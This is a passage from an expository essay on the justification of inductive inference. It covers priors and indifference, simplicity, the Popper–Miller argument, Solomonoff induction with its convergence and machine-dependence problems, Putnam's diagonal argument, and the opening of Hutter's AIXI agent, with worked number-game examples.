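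Jaynes and others tried to rescue the principle of indifference by looking for the prior that stays the same under every redescription that leaves the problem unchanged. This works in some cases, but Norton argues that it fails where it should be most useful. The less a learner knows, the more redescriptions leave her problem unchanged, until no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. If she knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, two simple ways of reversing the scale are enough to rule out every distribution. Peter Millican, in *Hume, Induction*, calls an argument built on Jaynes's method the "last best hope" for justifying induction by probability, and suspects that its presuppositions are open to Hume's doubt too.

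Norton's response is unusual because he keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the idea that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so a low probability expresses disbelief. Someone who knows nothing about whether there is life in orbit around Sirius cannot give "life" a low probability without giving "no life" a high one. To represent complete ignorance, Norton would instead give every claim that might be true or false the same value, "ignorance".

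Another proposal is to represent ignorance by a set of priors and update each one separately. Martin and colleagues mention a problem with the extreme case. If the set is so wide that the lowest probability it gives a hypothesis is zero, that lowest probability stays zero whatever the evidence, so a learner who started with no opinion could never form one.

Equal priors on an infinite list of hypotheses cannot sum to one, because their total is infinite if each is positive and zero if each is zero. The statistician Bruno de Finetti accepted equal priors of zero by dropping *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive cases is the sum of their individual probabilities. Anyone who keeps that rule has to favour some hypotheses over others, with priors that approach zero along the list.

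### Simplicity

A natural way to make the priors dwindle is to give lower ones to hypotheses that take longer to state. Suppose the toy grammar for the number game has an extra rule that takes a basic concept and removes one number between 1 and 100, and the learner uses this rule for one hypothesis in a hundred. "Powers of two except 32" then has a prior of 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.00003, while "powers of two" has about 0.3, so the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against the gap. The gap's low prior comes from the extra choices needed to specify it, not from a separate judgment that gaps at 32 are implausible. The universal prior extends this idea to all computer programs.

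But the length of a hypothesis depends on the language. If a language had a single word for the set {2, 4, 8, 16, 64}, its speakers would have to describe the full set as that word "plus 32", and a preference for shorter hypotheses would favour the set without 32. This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, since a simplicity prior needs a vocabulary before it can assign probabilities.

Martin and colleagues also take up a different difficulty, raised by Popper. Scientists like simple theories partly because their claims are definite and easy to test, but a more definite theory can be false in more ways. "The orbit is a circle" entails "the orbit is an ellipse", because a circle is a special case of an ellipse. So the circle can never be more probable than the ellipse, however simple it is. Popper concluded that science does not aim at high probability.

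A Bayesian can avoid this problem by comparing the circle with "an ellipse that is not a circle". These hypotheses exclude each other, so either may have the higher prior. The hypotheses in the number game are already mutually exclusive, since each specifies exactly one hidden set. Using mutually exclusive hypotheses makes a preference for simplicity coherent, but it provides no evidence that orbits, or the sets people pick in guessing games, tend to be simple.

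### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Priors can sometimes be learned from related problems. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum showed in 2007 how a *hierarchical* model can do this. In their introductory example, each bag opened so far has contained marbles of a single colour. If one marble from a new bag is black, people expect the rest of that bag to be black too. The earlier bags showed that each bag tends to hold one colour, though not which colour the new bag would hold. The model has hypotheses about individual bags and, one level up, about bags in general, and it updates both levels by Bayes's rule.

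The same method works on the gap at 32. Suppose the learner has played 20 rounds against the same opponent, who revealed the set after each round, and none of the sets had a gap. If she began by giving equal weight to every rate at which the opponent might leave gaps, then by Laplace's formula the chance of a gap in the next round is 1/22. If that round is about powers of two and the draws are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the full set has a posterior probability of 0.97.

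She could have chosen a different prior one level up. Harold Jeffreys recommended one that gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. With that prior, the chance of a gap is 1/42 and the full set ends at 0.98. The two versions of indifference gave 0.19 and 0.59, so the arbitrary choice matters much less when it is made one level up. This advantage is probably the best reason to use learned priors.

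A hierarchical model does not remove the choice of prior altogether. Its upper level has a prior of its own, and a third level would need one too. The learner must also judge which earlier tasks are relevant. If she faces a new opponent, she has to decide how much the 20 rounds tell her about this one. She could learn that by playing many opponents, but only if she assumes that opponents have something in common.

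Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, argues that the search for universal formal rules of induction was a mistake. On his "material" view, facts about a subject justify inductions about it, and he thinks that Hume's problem cannot arise in its usual form once we stop looking for a universal rule. Learned priors fit this view well, because the learner's knowledge of her opponent makes her inference a good one. The view is less encouraging for the designer of a general learner, which has to start without knowing any facts about its subject.

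### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, seem to be a problem for any such learner. They show that if we give equal weight to every possible way of assigning answers to a set of questions, every method of learning does equally well, on average, on the questions it has not yet seen. Carnap's four balls, with equal weight on each arrangement, are a small example. After two blue balls, predicting a third blue ball and predicting a change are each right half the time.

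The theorems imply that no method beats the others in every possible world, and that every learner makes assumptions, even one advertised as free of them. They do not imply that all methods are equally good in this world or that general intelligence is impossible, because they rest on giving every possible world equal weight. That weighting is itself a prior, and a strange one, since nearly all the worlds it covers have no pattern. It in effect assumes that the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and the conclusion that nobody can learn follows from that assumption. Anyone who gives extra weight to worlds with patterns no longer makes that assumption, but still has to specify which patterns.

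### When learners come to agree

Arbitrary priors are less of a worry when evidence eventually makes them irrelevant, as it often does. The two learners who began the number game with priors of 0.1 and 0.5 for powers of two were still far apart after one draw, but after four draws their posteriors were 0.998 and 0.9998.

The statistician R. A. Fisher objected in 1934 by asking why the prior should be in the reasoning at all if it makes no difference in a large sample. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) transcribes a 1957 dictation disc in which Savage answers that the prior's influence does fade, but how fast depends on the prior. He was so sure that extrasensory perception does not exist that it would take "tremendous amounts of data" to change his mind. A sceptic who starts at a billion to one against needs evidence that doubles the odds about 30 times to reach an even chance.

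Evidence can also change a learner's opinion without changing the probability she reports. Popper missed this in a "paradox" he published in 1958. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 1/2, and she still gives it 1/2 after a million tosses that divide evenly, so the tosses seem irrelevant. Savage wrote to him that she would predict the next *two* tosses differently in the two cases. If she starts with equal weight on every possible bias, her probability of two heads is 1/3 before any tosses and very close to 1/4 after the million. Stigler's diagnosis is that Popper, who reprinted the example essentially unchanged, looked only at the average of the learner's distribution, which stayed the same while the distribution narrowed around it.

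David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two learners agree about which events have a probability of zero, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they share more evidence. Norton points out that theorems of this sort depend on countable additivity, the rule that de Finetti gave up. The certainty also rests on the learners' own probabilities, so their predictions may not converge if the world is one to which both gave a probability of zero.

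The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence can take. Suppose one learner is fairly sure that the hidden set will switch to odd numbers after the thousandth draw, and another gives this a tiny prior. They may make almost the same predictions for the first thousand draws, and appear to have converged, but then disagree sharply about the next one.

In other cases the learners move apart. Two people each give a claim a probability of 0.5 and then hear the same source assert it three times. One thinks the source is right nine times in ten, and the other thinks it is wrong nine times in ten. If both treat the assertions as independent, they end at 0.999 and 0.001. Both followed Bayes's rule, but they disagreed about the likelihoods, so more of the same evidence will widen the gap.

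### The Popper–Miller argument

Given a suitable prior, evidence can raise the probability of a theory. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature*, Popper and Miller (1983) tried to show that none of this increase is inductive. David Deutsch has since adopted their argument.

Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. The theory *h* is that the number is 1, and the evidence *e* is that it is 4 or less. P(*h*) is 0.1, P(*e*) is 0.4, and *h* entails *e*. Learning *e* leaves four equally likely possibilities, so the probability of *h* rises to 0.25.

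Popper and Miller split the theory h into two claims, "h or e" and "h or not-e", where e is the evidence. Anyone who accepts both must accept h, because if h were false then e and not-e would both have to be true. The split is possible for any theory and any evidence.

| Claim | True if the number is | Before e | After e | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| h or e | 1 to 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.60 |
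| h or not-e | 1, or 5 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.45 |

The changes in the last two rows add up to the change in the probability of h, and this too holds in general. At least one of "h or e" and "h or not-e" is always true, and both are true exactly when h is. Their probabilities therefore add up to 1 + P(h) before the evidence and 1 + P(h | e) after it, a difference of P(h | e) − P(h).

The signs are general as well. "h or e" follows from e, so its probability goes up to 1, a gain of 1 − P(h or e). "h or not-e" is false only when e is true and h is false, so its probability starts at 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h | e)). Once e is known, "not-e" is out of the question, and the probability becomes P(h | e). The change is

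−(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

which is never positive. In the example it is −0.6 × 0.75, or −0.45.

The critics accept the algebra up to this point, but the next step is an interpretation. Popper and Miller say that "h or e" is the part of the theory that follows deductively from the evidence. "h or not-e" is the weakest claim that yields h when added to "h or e", so they call it the part that goes beyond the evidence. Induction is supposed to support that part, but the evidence always lowers its probability unless e was already certain or makes h certain. They conclude that all probabilistic support is "purely deductive", and call the result "completely devastating" to the inductive reading of probability.

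### Does "h or not-e" go beyond the evidence?

Donald Gillies defended a blunter form of the argument in 1986. He argued that "h or e" follows from e, so any support e gives it must be deductive. Any inductive support would have to go to "h or not-e", which receives none. Burke Townsend, in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989), criticised the idea that part of support is deductive. The evidence "4 or less" refutes the theory that the number is 7, but it raises the probability of "the number is 7, or it is 4 or less" from 0.5 to 1. On Gillies's reading, the refuted theory has therefore received 0.5 of deductive support.

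Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, also denied that the gain in "h or e" is purely deductive, using two examples. In the first, the evidence raises a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6, and in the second it lowers a hypothesis from 0.7 to 0.6. The logical relations are the same in both, and "h or not-e" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in both. The difference comes entirely from "h or e", which gains 0.3 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. Logic guarantees that "h or e" ends at 1, but the size of the increase depends on the prior. Eells argues that if learning from experience means changing one's credences in the right way, this change counts as learning from experience, even though the evidence entails "h or e".

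The statistician I. J. Good was among the first to reply to the Popper/Miller argument, in a 1984 letter to *Nature*. The editor deleted his title, "The Inevitability of Inductive Probability", as Good noted in *A Reinstatement, in Response to Gillies, of Redhead's Argument* (1987). In *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument* (1990), Good observed that evidence e that refutes a theory h still entails a "part" of it, since "h or e" follows from e whatever h is. He thought it absurd to say that only the other part had been refuted. The argument's weak point is probably elsewhere. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, on the website Intellectual Mathematics, replies that someone who finds the parallel postulate false has no reason to reject Euclid's other axioms.

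J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman reversed the argument by splitting the theory h into "h and e" or "h and not-e". In the ten-number example, "h and e" then gets the entire gain. Howson rejected this split in *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* because the pieces are not parts of h. A part of a theory should follow from it, whereas "h and e" is at least as strong as the theory.

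Howson preferred a criticism made by Michael Redhead. If the number is 1, then it is 1 or above 4, so h entails "h or not-e". But the evidence raises the probability of h and lowers the probability of "h or not-e". Support measured as a change in probability therefore doesn't pass from a claim to its consequences. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem shows nothing more than this. If the support for a theory is the sum of the support for two parts, and the deductive part gains more support than the theory does, then the other part must lose support. That is true of any measure of support that adds up in this way, whether or not it is based on probability.

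The argument fails at its central claim, which Richard Jeffrey disputed in 1984, that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. Suppose h is "the number is 1" and e is "the number is 4 or less". Then h implies that the number is a square, and this consequence seems to go beyond the evidence, because e does not settle whether the number is a square. But the consequence does not follow from "h or not-e", which would also be true of 6, or from "h or e". It follows only from the two together, so splitting h into these two parts leaves it out of both. Yet the evidence supports it, because e raises the probability of a square from 0.3 to 0.5.

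Intellectual Mathematics makes the same objection with Pythagoras's theorem, which needs the parallel postulate and the other axioms together, and reports that Popper and Miller admitted facts of this kind. They replied that no such case shows support without *some* deductive connection between the evidence and the claim. But this follows from the algebra for any claim, and doesn't show that "h or not-e" captures everything beyond the evidence. They also challenged their critics to define the excess content better. Alberto Mura did so in *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive* (1989), building on Jeffrey's remarks. Under Mura's definition, typical predictions from past cases are purely inductive.

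Martin and colleagues take Popper and Miller's side against Bayes and offer a method without priors. They give each basic hypothesis a *possibility*, which is the chance, if that hypothesis were true, of getting data that fit it at least as badly as the actual data do. The support for a claim is 1 minus the highest possibility among the basic hypotheses that make the claim false. Ten successes in ten trials give the claim "the success rate is between 0.7 and 0.9" a possibility of about 0.42 but no support, because higher rates fit the data better. If the statistical model is right, a true hypothesis is guaranteed to receive a possibility of 5 percent or less at most 5 percent of the time. Bayesian posteriors lack this guarantee without further assumptions.

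In this framework, "h or not-e" can gain support, provided that every alternative to h explains the data less than perfectly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because support for every open claim starts at zero and so cannot fall. In the ten-number example, "h or not-e" started with a probability of 0.7 mostly because "not-e" was likely, and it fell because "not-e" turned out to be false. The method also doesn't help with the swans. The white law and the violet law both entail the observations, so if both are on the list, both remain fully possible and neither gains any support. Martin and colleagues would count this neutrality as a virtue, but a learner who has to predict the colour of the next swan needs some way to choose between the laws.

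Carnap's example of four balls shows that the fall in the probability of "h or not-e" has little to do with induction. Let e be the statement that the first two balls are blue, and h the statement that the third is blue. The table gives the change in probability under each of Carnap's two priors.

| Claim | Equal weight on each arrangement | Equal weight on each total |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | +0.25 |
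| h or e | +0.375 | +0.417 |
| h or not-e | −0.375 | −0.167 |

The probability of "h or not-e" falls in both columns, but only the prior that gives equal weight to each total lets the learner learn anything about the third ball from the first two.

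## Covering every computable hypothesis: Solomonoff induction

The toy grammar for the number game could not express "multiples of three". Listing every subset of the numbers from 1 to 100 solved that problem, but it gave the learner no reason to expect one unseen number more than another. Solomonoff's theory of induction tries to solve both problems. Its hypothesis space contains every hypothesis a computer program can express, and the prior of each hypothesis depends on the length of its program.

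### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, some machine of this kind can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by fixed rules. A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can imitate all the others. Its input begins with a coded description of another machine, called a *program*, and it then does whatever that machine would do. Programs here are strings of 0s and 1s, so a program's length is its number of bits.

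The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain more or less all of them. The complexity of a hypothesis that involves chance, such as "this coin lands heads seven times in ten", is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

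### The universal prior

Suppose someone feeds random bits to the universal machine, tossing a coin for each one. The chance of entering a particular 5-bit program is 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32. The universal prior of a string *x* is the chance that the machine's output will begin with *x*:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that only adds unused bits to the end of a shorter one. Given *x*, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* followed by a 1.

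In a variant of the number game, the opponent goes through the numbers in order and writes 1 for each number in the hidden set and 0 for each number outside it. The first four symbols are 0101, so 2 and 4 are in the set and 1 and 3 are not. Suppose only three programs fit these symbols, with the invented lengths shown in the table.

| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Posterior after 0101 | Posterior after 010100 |
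|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 5 | 1/32 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Powers of two above 1 | 7 | 1/128 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Only 2 and 4 | 9 | 1/512 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The three weights add up to 21/512, so M(0101) is about 0.041. The learner gives 6 a probability of 0.76 of being in the set. When she learns that it isn't, she rules out "even numbers" and gives 8 a probability of 0.80. Each program predicts a definite symbol, so its likelihood is always 1 or 0. Updating therefore means deleting the programs that were wrong and rescaling the weights of the others.

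The real sum has infinitely many terms, including programs for every set the toy grammar missed. It also includes "powers of two except 32", which again gets a low prior because the exception takes extra bits to write.

Solomonoff induction treats Goodman's "grue" hypotheses similarly. A program that prints 1s and then switches to 0s after the *n*th symbol has to contain the number *n* in some form. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after *n* 1s in a row, the probability of a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of *n*. Oddly, this makes a 0 more probable after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because the first number is easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter think that some caution about simple numbers is reasonable, and add that a learner who had lost count would average out these peaks in probability. They also show that the probability of "1s for ever"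 approaches 1 as the run continues, whereas under Laplace's prior it stayed at zero.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions are good whenever the source of the data is computable. Suppose a program of K bits can calculate the source's probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability that the next symbol is 1 and the source's own probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over infinitely many predictions, is at most

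(ln 2)/2 × K

or about 0.35 K. For a 100-bit source, the total is at most about 35. On average, then, the predictor's probability is wrong by 0.1 or more fewer than 3,500 times, however long the data continue. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the source's probabilities.

The proof is easier to follow if we write the predictor as a Bayesian mixture of probabilistic sources, each with a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is that source's own complexity. This form agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor. The true source μ is one term of the mixture, and no term is negative, so for every string *x*

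M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

The mixture is said to *dominate* each of its members. Suppose the source is a deterministic 100-bit program, and the learner always bets on the symbol she considers more probable. Whenever she loses a bet, the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half the remaining weight, and they are eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weight of the true program, which is never wrong. The total can therefore halve at most 100 times, so she loses at most 100 bets.

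When the source involves chance, the inequality limits the *logarithmic loss*, which for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. On any string, the predictor's total loss exceeds the source's by at most K bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same kind of limit relative to any machine, using the length of the program that imitates it. In natural logarithms, the K bits become K ln 2. The expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the predictor's probability and the source's, so the expected sum of these squared differences is at most (K ln 2)/2.

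The theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space. This assumption is much weaker here than for a learner with two hypotheses, but it is still an assumption about the world. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every known physical system is computable, given random bits for quantum events. They also show that the predictor can do well without realizability. For example, a coin might have a bias that no program can calculate exactly, but if some computable method predicts its tosses well, Solomonoff's predictor will too, because it dominates that method.

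The theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. In one of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, a source repeats a single image whose complexity is about a million bits, so the bound on future errors is huge before the first image. Once the predictor has processed one copy, the bound is very small. But if the source switches to something new after the thousandth image, the predictor will make more errors then.

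The theorem also concerns only predictions. According to Solomonoff's 1964 paper, his methods are "meant to bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws". The predictor averages over infinitely many programs without having to select one. Someone could pick the program with the most weight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it describes the source's real workings or that anybody could understand it. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only the predictions matter for making decisions. That view is reasonable for a gambler, but less so for a physicist who wants to know why the planets move as they do.

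### A prior that depends on the machine

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. To find M(0101), one would have to know which programs produce output beginning with 0101. Some programs run for a very long time before they write anything, others run forever without writing anything, and no general procedure can tell them apart. One can run all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) whenever one produces the string. The running total rises towards M(0101), but nobody can tell how close it is. Functions that a program can approach from below in this way are called *semicomputable*.

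The prior also depends on which universal machine we choose. Suppose a translating program of *c* bits lets machine V run programs written for machine U. Any U-program then becomes a V-program with *c* extra bits, so a string's complexity on V is at most *c* bits higher than on U, and V's prior for the string is at least 2^(−c) times U's. Because *c* is the same for every string, it adds little to the complexity per symbol of a very long string. This result, the *invariance theorem*, is the usual reason for calling Kolmogorov complexity objective.

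For a small data set, the constant can matter more than the data. If *c* is 100, the two priors may differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. In the original number game, each draw of a power of two multiplied the odds by 8.3, or about three bits of evidence. A learner would need 33 such draws to overcome a 100-bit disadvantage in the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short string and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The prediction thus depends on the choice of machine, as it depended on the choice between "green" and "grue" in Goodman's problem.

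Their first reply is that such a machine would be unnatural, since its designer would have to build the string into it. They suggest counting a machine as natural if a short program can translate between it and an agreed reference machine. But they concede that no reference machine has been agreed on, and that choosing the most natural one for this purpose is circular. Their second reply is to put what we already know before the new data, including the whole of science if necessary, so that the string is never short. This reply seems better because it makes the choice of machine matter less for most practical questions. But it does not help a learner that starts without data, which is when a universal prior seemed most necessary.

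Even long strings do not entirely remove the dependence on the choice of machine. If the source is computable, any two of these predictors will converge with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them, there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge. Solomonoff long considered the dependence a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings, he accepted the choice as a subjective element that carries prior information.

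### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a universal learning machine is impossible. He was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a design for such a machine. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) reconstructs the argument around two conditions. A universal learner should eventually detect any computable pattern, meaning that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above one half and stays there. It should also be computable itself, because no one could follow an uncomputable method.

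No learner can meet both conditions. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first symbol is 1.
2. If the answer is above one half, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Show the predictor the symbol, ask for the probability that the next one is 1, and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
4. Continue for ever.

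The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program that contains a copy of the predictor can print it. So there is a computable pattern that the predictor never detects.

Laplace's rule, for example, gives the next symbol a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after *s* 1s in *n* symbols. Suppose we make the next symbol 1 whenever this probability is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. That returns it to 1/2, so the third symbol is 1, and so on. The sequence is 101010…, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never detects. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but running the same procedure on it would produce some other sequence that it fails to predict.

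One of Putnam's examples of a computable pattern was a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that our existing methods could establish such a law if it were true, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it, and that no physicist would take the prime-number law seriously. Putnam's position seems stronger, at least for a learner that is supposed to be general.

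Putnam believed that scientists have a method that avoids the problem. They keep a queue of proposed hypotheses and use the first one that is consistent with the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, following Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that a queue guaranteed to contain every computable hypothesis of this kind would itself be uncomputable, because no program can list them all without including some that stop making predictions. If Putnam's scientists may receive hypotheses from outside, a Bayesian may too. Neither method is universal when it has to generate its own hypotheses by computation.

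### Why Solomonoff's predictor escapes

Solomonoff's predictor detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it must be uncomputable. It is less obvious how far it is from being computable. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970 by widening the class of hypotheses to include all the semicomputable ones. Some of these come from programs that stop producing output, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1. The advantage is that a program can list the whole class, and the mixture of its members is itself a member.

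This suggested treating the programs as rival methods of prediction rather than as hypotheses about the world, which avoids assuming that nature is computable. On every sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds each rival's by at most a constant number of bits. If the semicomputable class contained all possible methods, including the mixture itself, the mixture would be the best possible learner in a clear sense.

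Sterkenburg found that this does not work, because a learner predicts with conditional probabilities. The probability of a 1 after *x* is M(x1)/M(x). A program can approach the numerator and denominator from below, but as both rise, the fraction may go up or down.

A version of Putnam's argument shows that no program can approach the predictions themselves from below. Suppose one could. Someone could then feed the predictor 1s until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, which must happen eventually because "all 1s" is a computable pattern. They would then write a 0, return to writing 1s until the estimate passed one half again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives the next bit a probability below one half infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem. Allowing still less computable methods does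 not help, since the diagonal argument can be repeated for the larger class.

The usual response is to treat Solomonoff's predictor as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which is also out of reach, though programs approximate it well enough to beat world champions. One approximation, *context tree weighting*, mixes efficiently over a huge class of hypotheses in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent symbols. These hypotheses are essentially Carnap's laws of finite span, so the method would never learn the pattern of the primes. Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor.

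Any such approximation is computable, so it fails to predict some computable pattern. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, concludes that defenders of the theory cannot answer both main objections at once. They can reply that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run, but this is true only of the uncomputable predictor. If they instead recommend computable approximations, these need not agree even in the long run. Sterkenburg adds that *every* computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. The comparison with chess fails here because the rules of chess determine which moves are better.

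### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to shorter programs, and it provably converges on the truth for any computable source. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that these two facts do not show that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg's argument relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. It shows that Solomonoff's predictors, one for each universal machine, are exactly the Bayesian mixtures with a semicomputable prior that gives positive weight to every semicomputable hypothesis. Using any of these predictors therefore means assuming that the source of the data belongs to that class. If it does, the convergence theorem shows that they succeed. But any Bayesian mixture converges on a source to which it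 gave positive prior weight, whether or not the prior favours simplicity.

Suppose the learner in the three-program example swaps two of the weights, giving "only 2 and 4" 1/32 and "even numbers" 1/512. If the set is the even numbers, the limit on her extra loss rises from 5 bits to 9, but she still converges. The simplicity preference speeds up learning if the truth is simple and slows it down otherwise. Most long programs must have tiny weights in any case, because there are infinitely many of them, but this is not evidence about the world.

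Rathmanner and Hutter instead defend the razor by deriving it from equal treatment of inputs. Suppose the learner gives every 9-bit input the same prior. The 5-bit program for "even numbers" ignores whatever follows it, so 2⁴ = 16 inputs run it. Four inputs run the 7-bit program, and one runs the 9-bit program. These counts have the same 16:4:1 ratio as the table, without an explicit preference for short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

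The derivation is elegant, but it shares a weakness with other arguments from indifference. Its result depends on how the possibilities are divided, and here the choice of machine determines the division. On another machine, "only 2 and 4" might take 5 bits and "even numbers" 9, and equal treatment would favour the first. Sterkenburg also points out that feeding the machines unevenly distributed random bits yields the same family of predictors, so neither equal treatment nor program length is essential to their reliability.

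Rathmanner and Hutter also offer some empirical evidence. Numbers with short descriptions appear especially often on the internet, and compression methods that look for simple repeating structure work well on pictures of natural scenery. This is a good reason to expect simple patterns in our world, but it cannot justify induction, because it is itself an induction from past cases.

### Whether new theories are already in the space

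Scientists sometimes think of a theory that no one had considered, and Bayes's rule doesn't cover that case. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the universal class "formally" solves the problem, because it already contains any reasonable hypothesis. A hypothesis that someone thinks of late gets the prior it always had, 2^(−K), and is updated on all the old evidence. A theory that fits the data only by listing them will have a long program and a tiny prior. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with astronomy, where the old Earth-centred model needed more and more circles to match the observations, and Copernicus's model was more elegant.

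This does answer one question about new theories, namely how much credence to give them once they are written down. It extends the correction that the learner with the toy grammar made when she thought of "even squares" to everything computable. Subject to the choice of machine, it also answers the worry that old evidence cannot support a theory invented to fit it.

But this learner never needs a new theory only because it runs every program from the start, which no real learner can do. A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 typed characters, and there are about 10³⁰ programs shorter than that. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to finish, even if it could tell which ones would never produce any output. A real learner must therefore choose a few programs to consider, and the prior helps little with that choice because it ranks programs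 by length, not by whether they fit the data. Including every theory in the space from the start replaces the problem of creating a theory with the problem of finding its program.

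## Choosing actions: AIXI and the problem of a learner inside its world

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence that it can't influence. An agent has a harder task, because its actions affect both what happens to it and what it observes. Hutter's AIXI extends the universal prior to this case. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation and a number called the *reward*. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, knowing only that the environment's probabilities are computable.

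### The AIXI formula

Let aₜ be the action in cycle *t*, oₜ the observation and rₜ the reward, and suppose the agent plans *m* cycles ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action as

argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)** adds up the weights of programs, each of which is a possible environment. It includes every program *q* that, given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. Programs that contradict the agent's past drop out, and shorter programs count for more.
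- **[rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ]** is the total reward in one possible future.
- **Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ)** averages over what the environment might return in the last cycle.
- **max(aₜ₊ₘ)** picks the best last action, given everything the agent will have seen by then.
- **The dots** stand for the same two steps, averaging and maximising, repeated back to the present.
- **argmax(aₜ)** is the present action that leads to the highest result.

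The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total wouldn't change which action comes out best.

Suppose the learner in the number game can bet. Her opponent keeps one hidden set for the whole game, either the even numbers or the powers of two above 1. In each round she makes one of two bets. The safe bet is that 8 is in the set, and it always wins 0.6 points, because 8 belongs to both sets. The risky bet is that 6 is not in the set, and it wins 1 point if she is right and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier example, the programs for the two sets are 5 and 7 bits long, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/128. She therefore gives the even numbers a probability of 0.8 and the powers of two a probability of 0.2.

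In a single round, the safe bet is worth 0.6 and the risky bet 0.2. Over *n* rounds, she could start with the risky bet and then repeat whichever bet pays more. If the set is the powers of two, she wins *n* points. If it is the even numbers, she wins nothing in the first round and 0.6 in each of the others. On average she wins

0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.6 × (n − 1) = 0.68n − 0.48

| Rounds left | Safe bet every time | Risky bet first |
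|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.32 |
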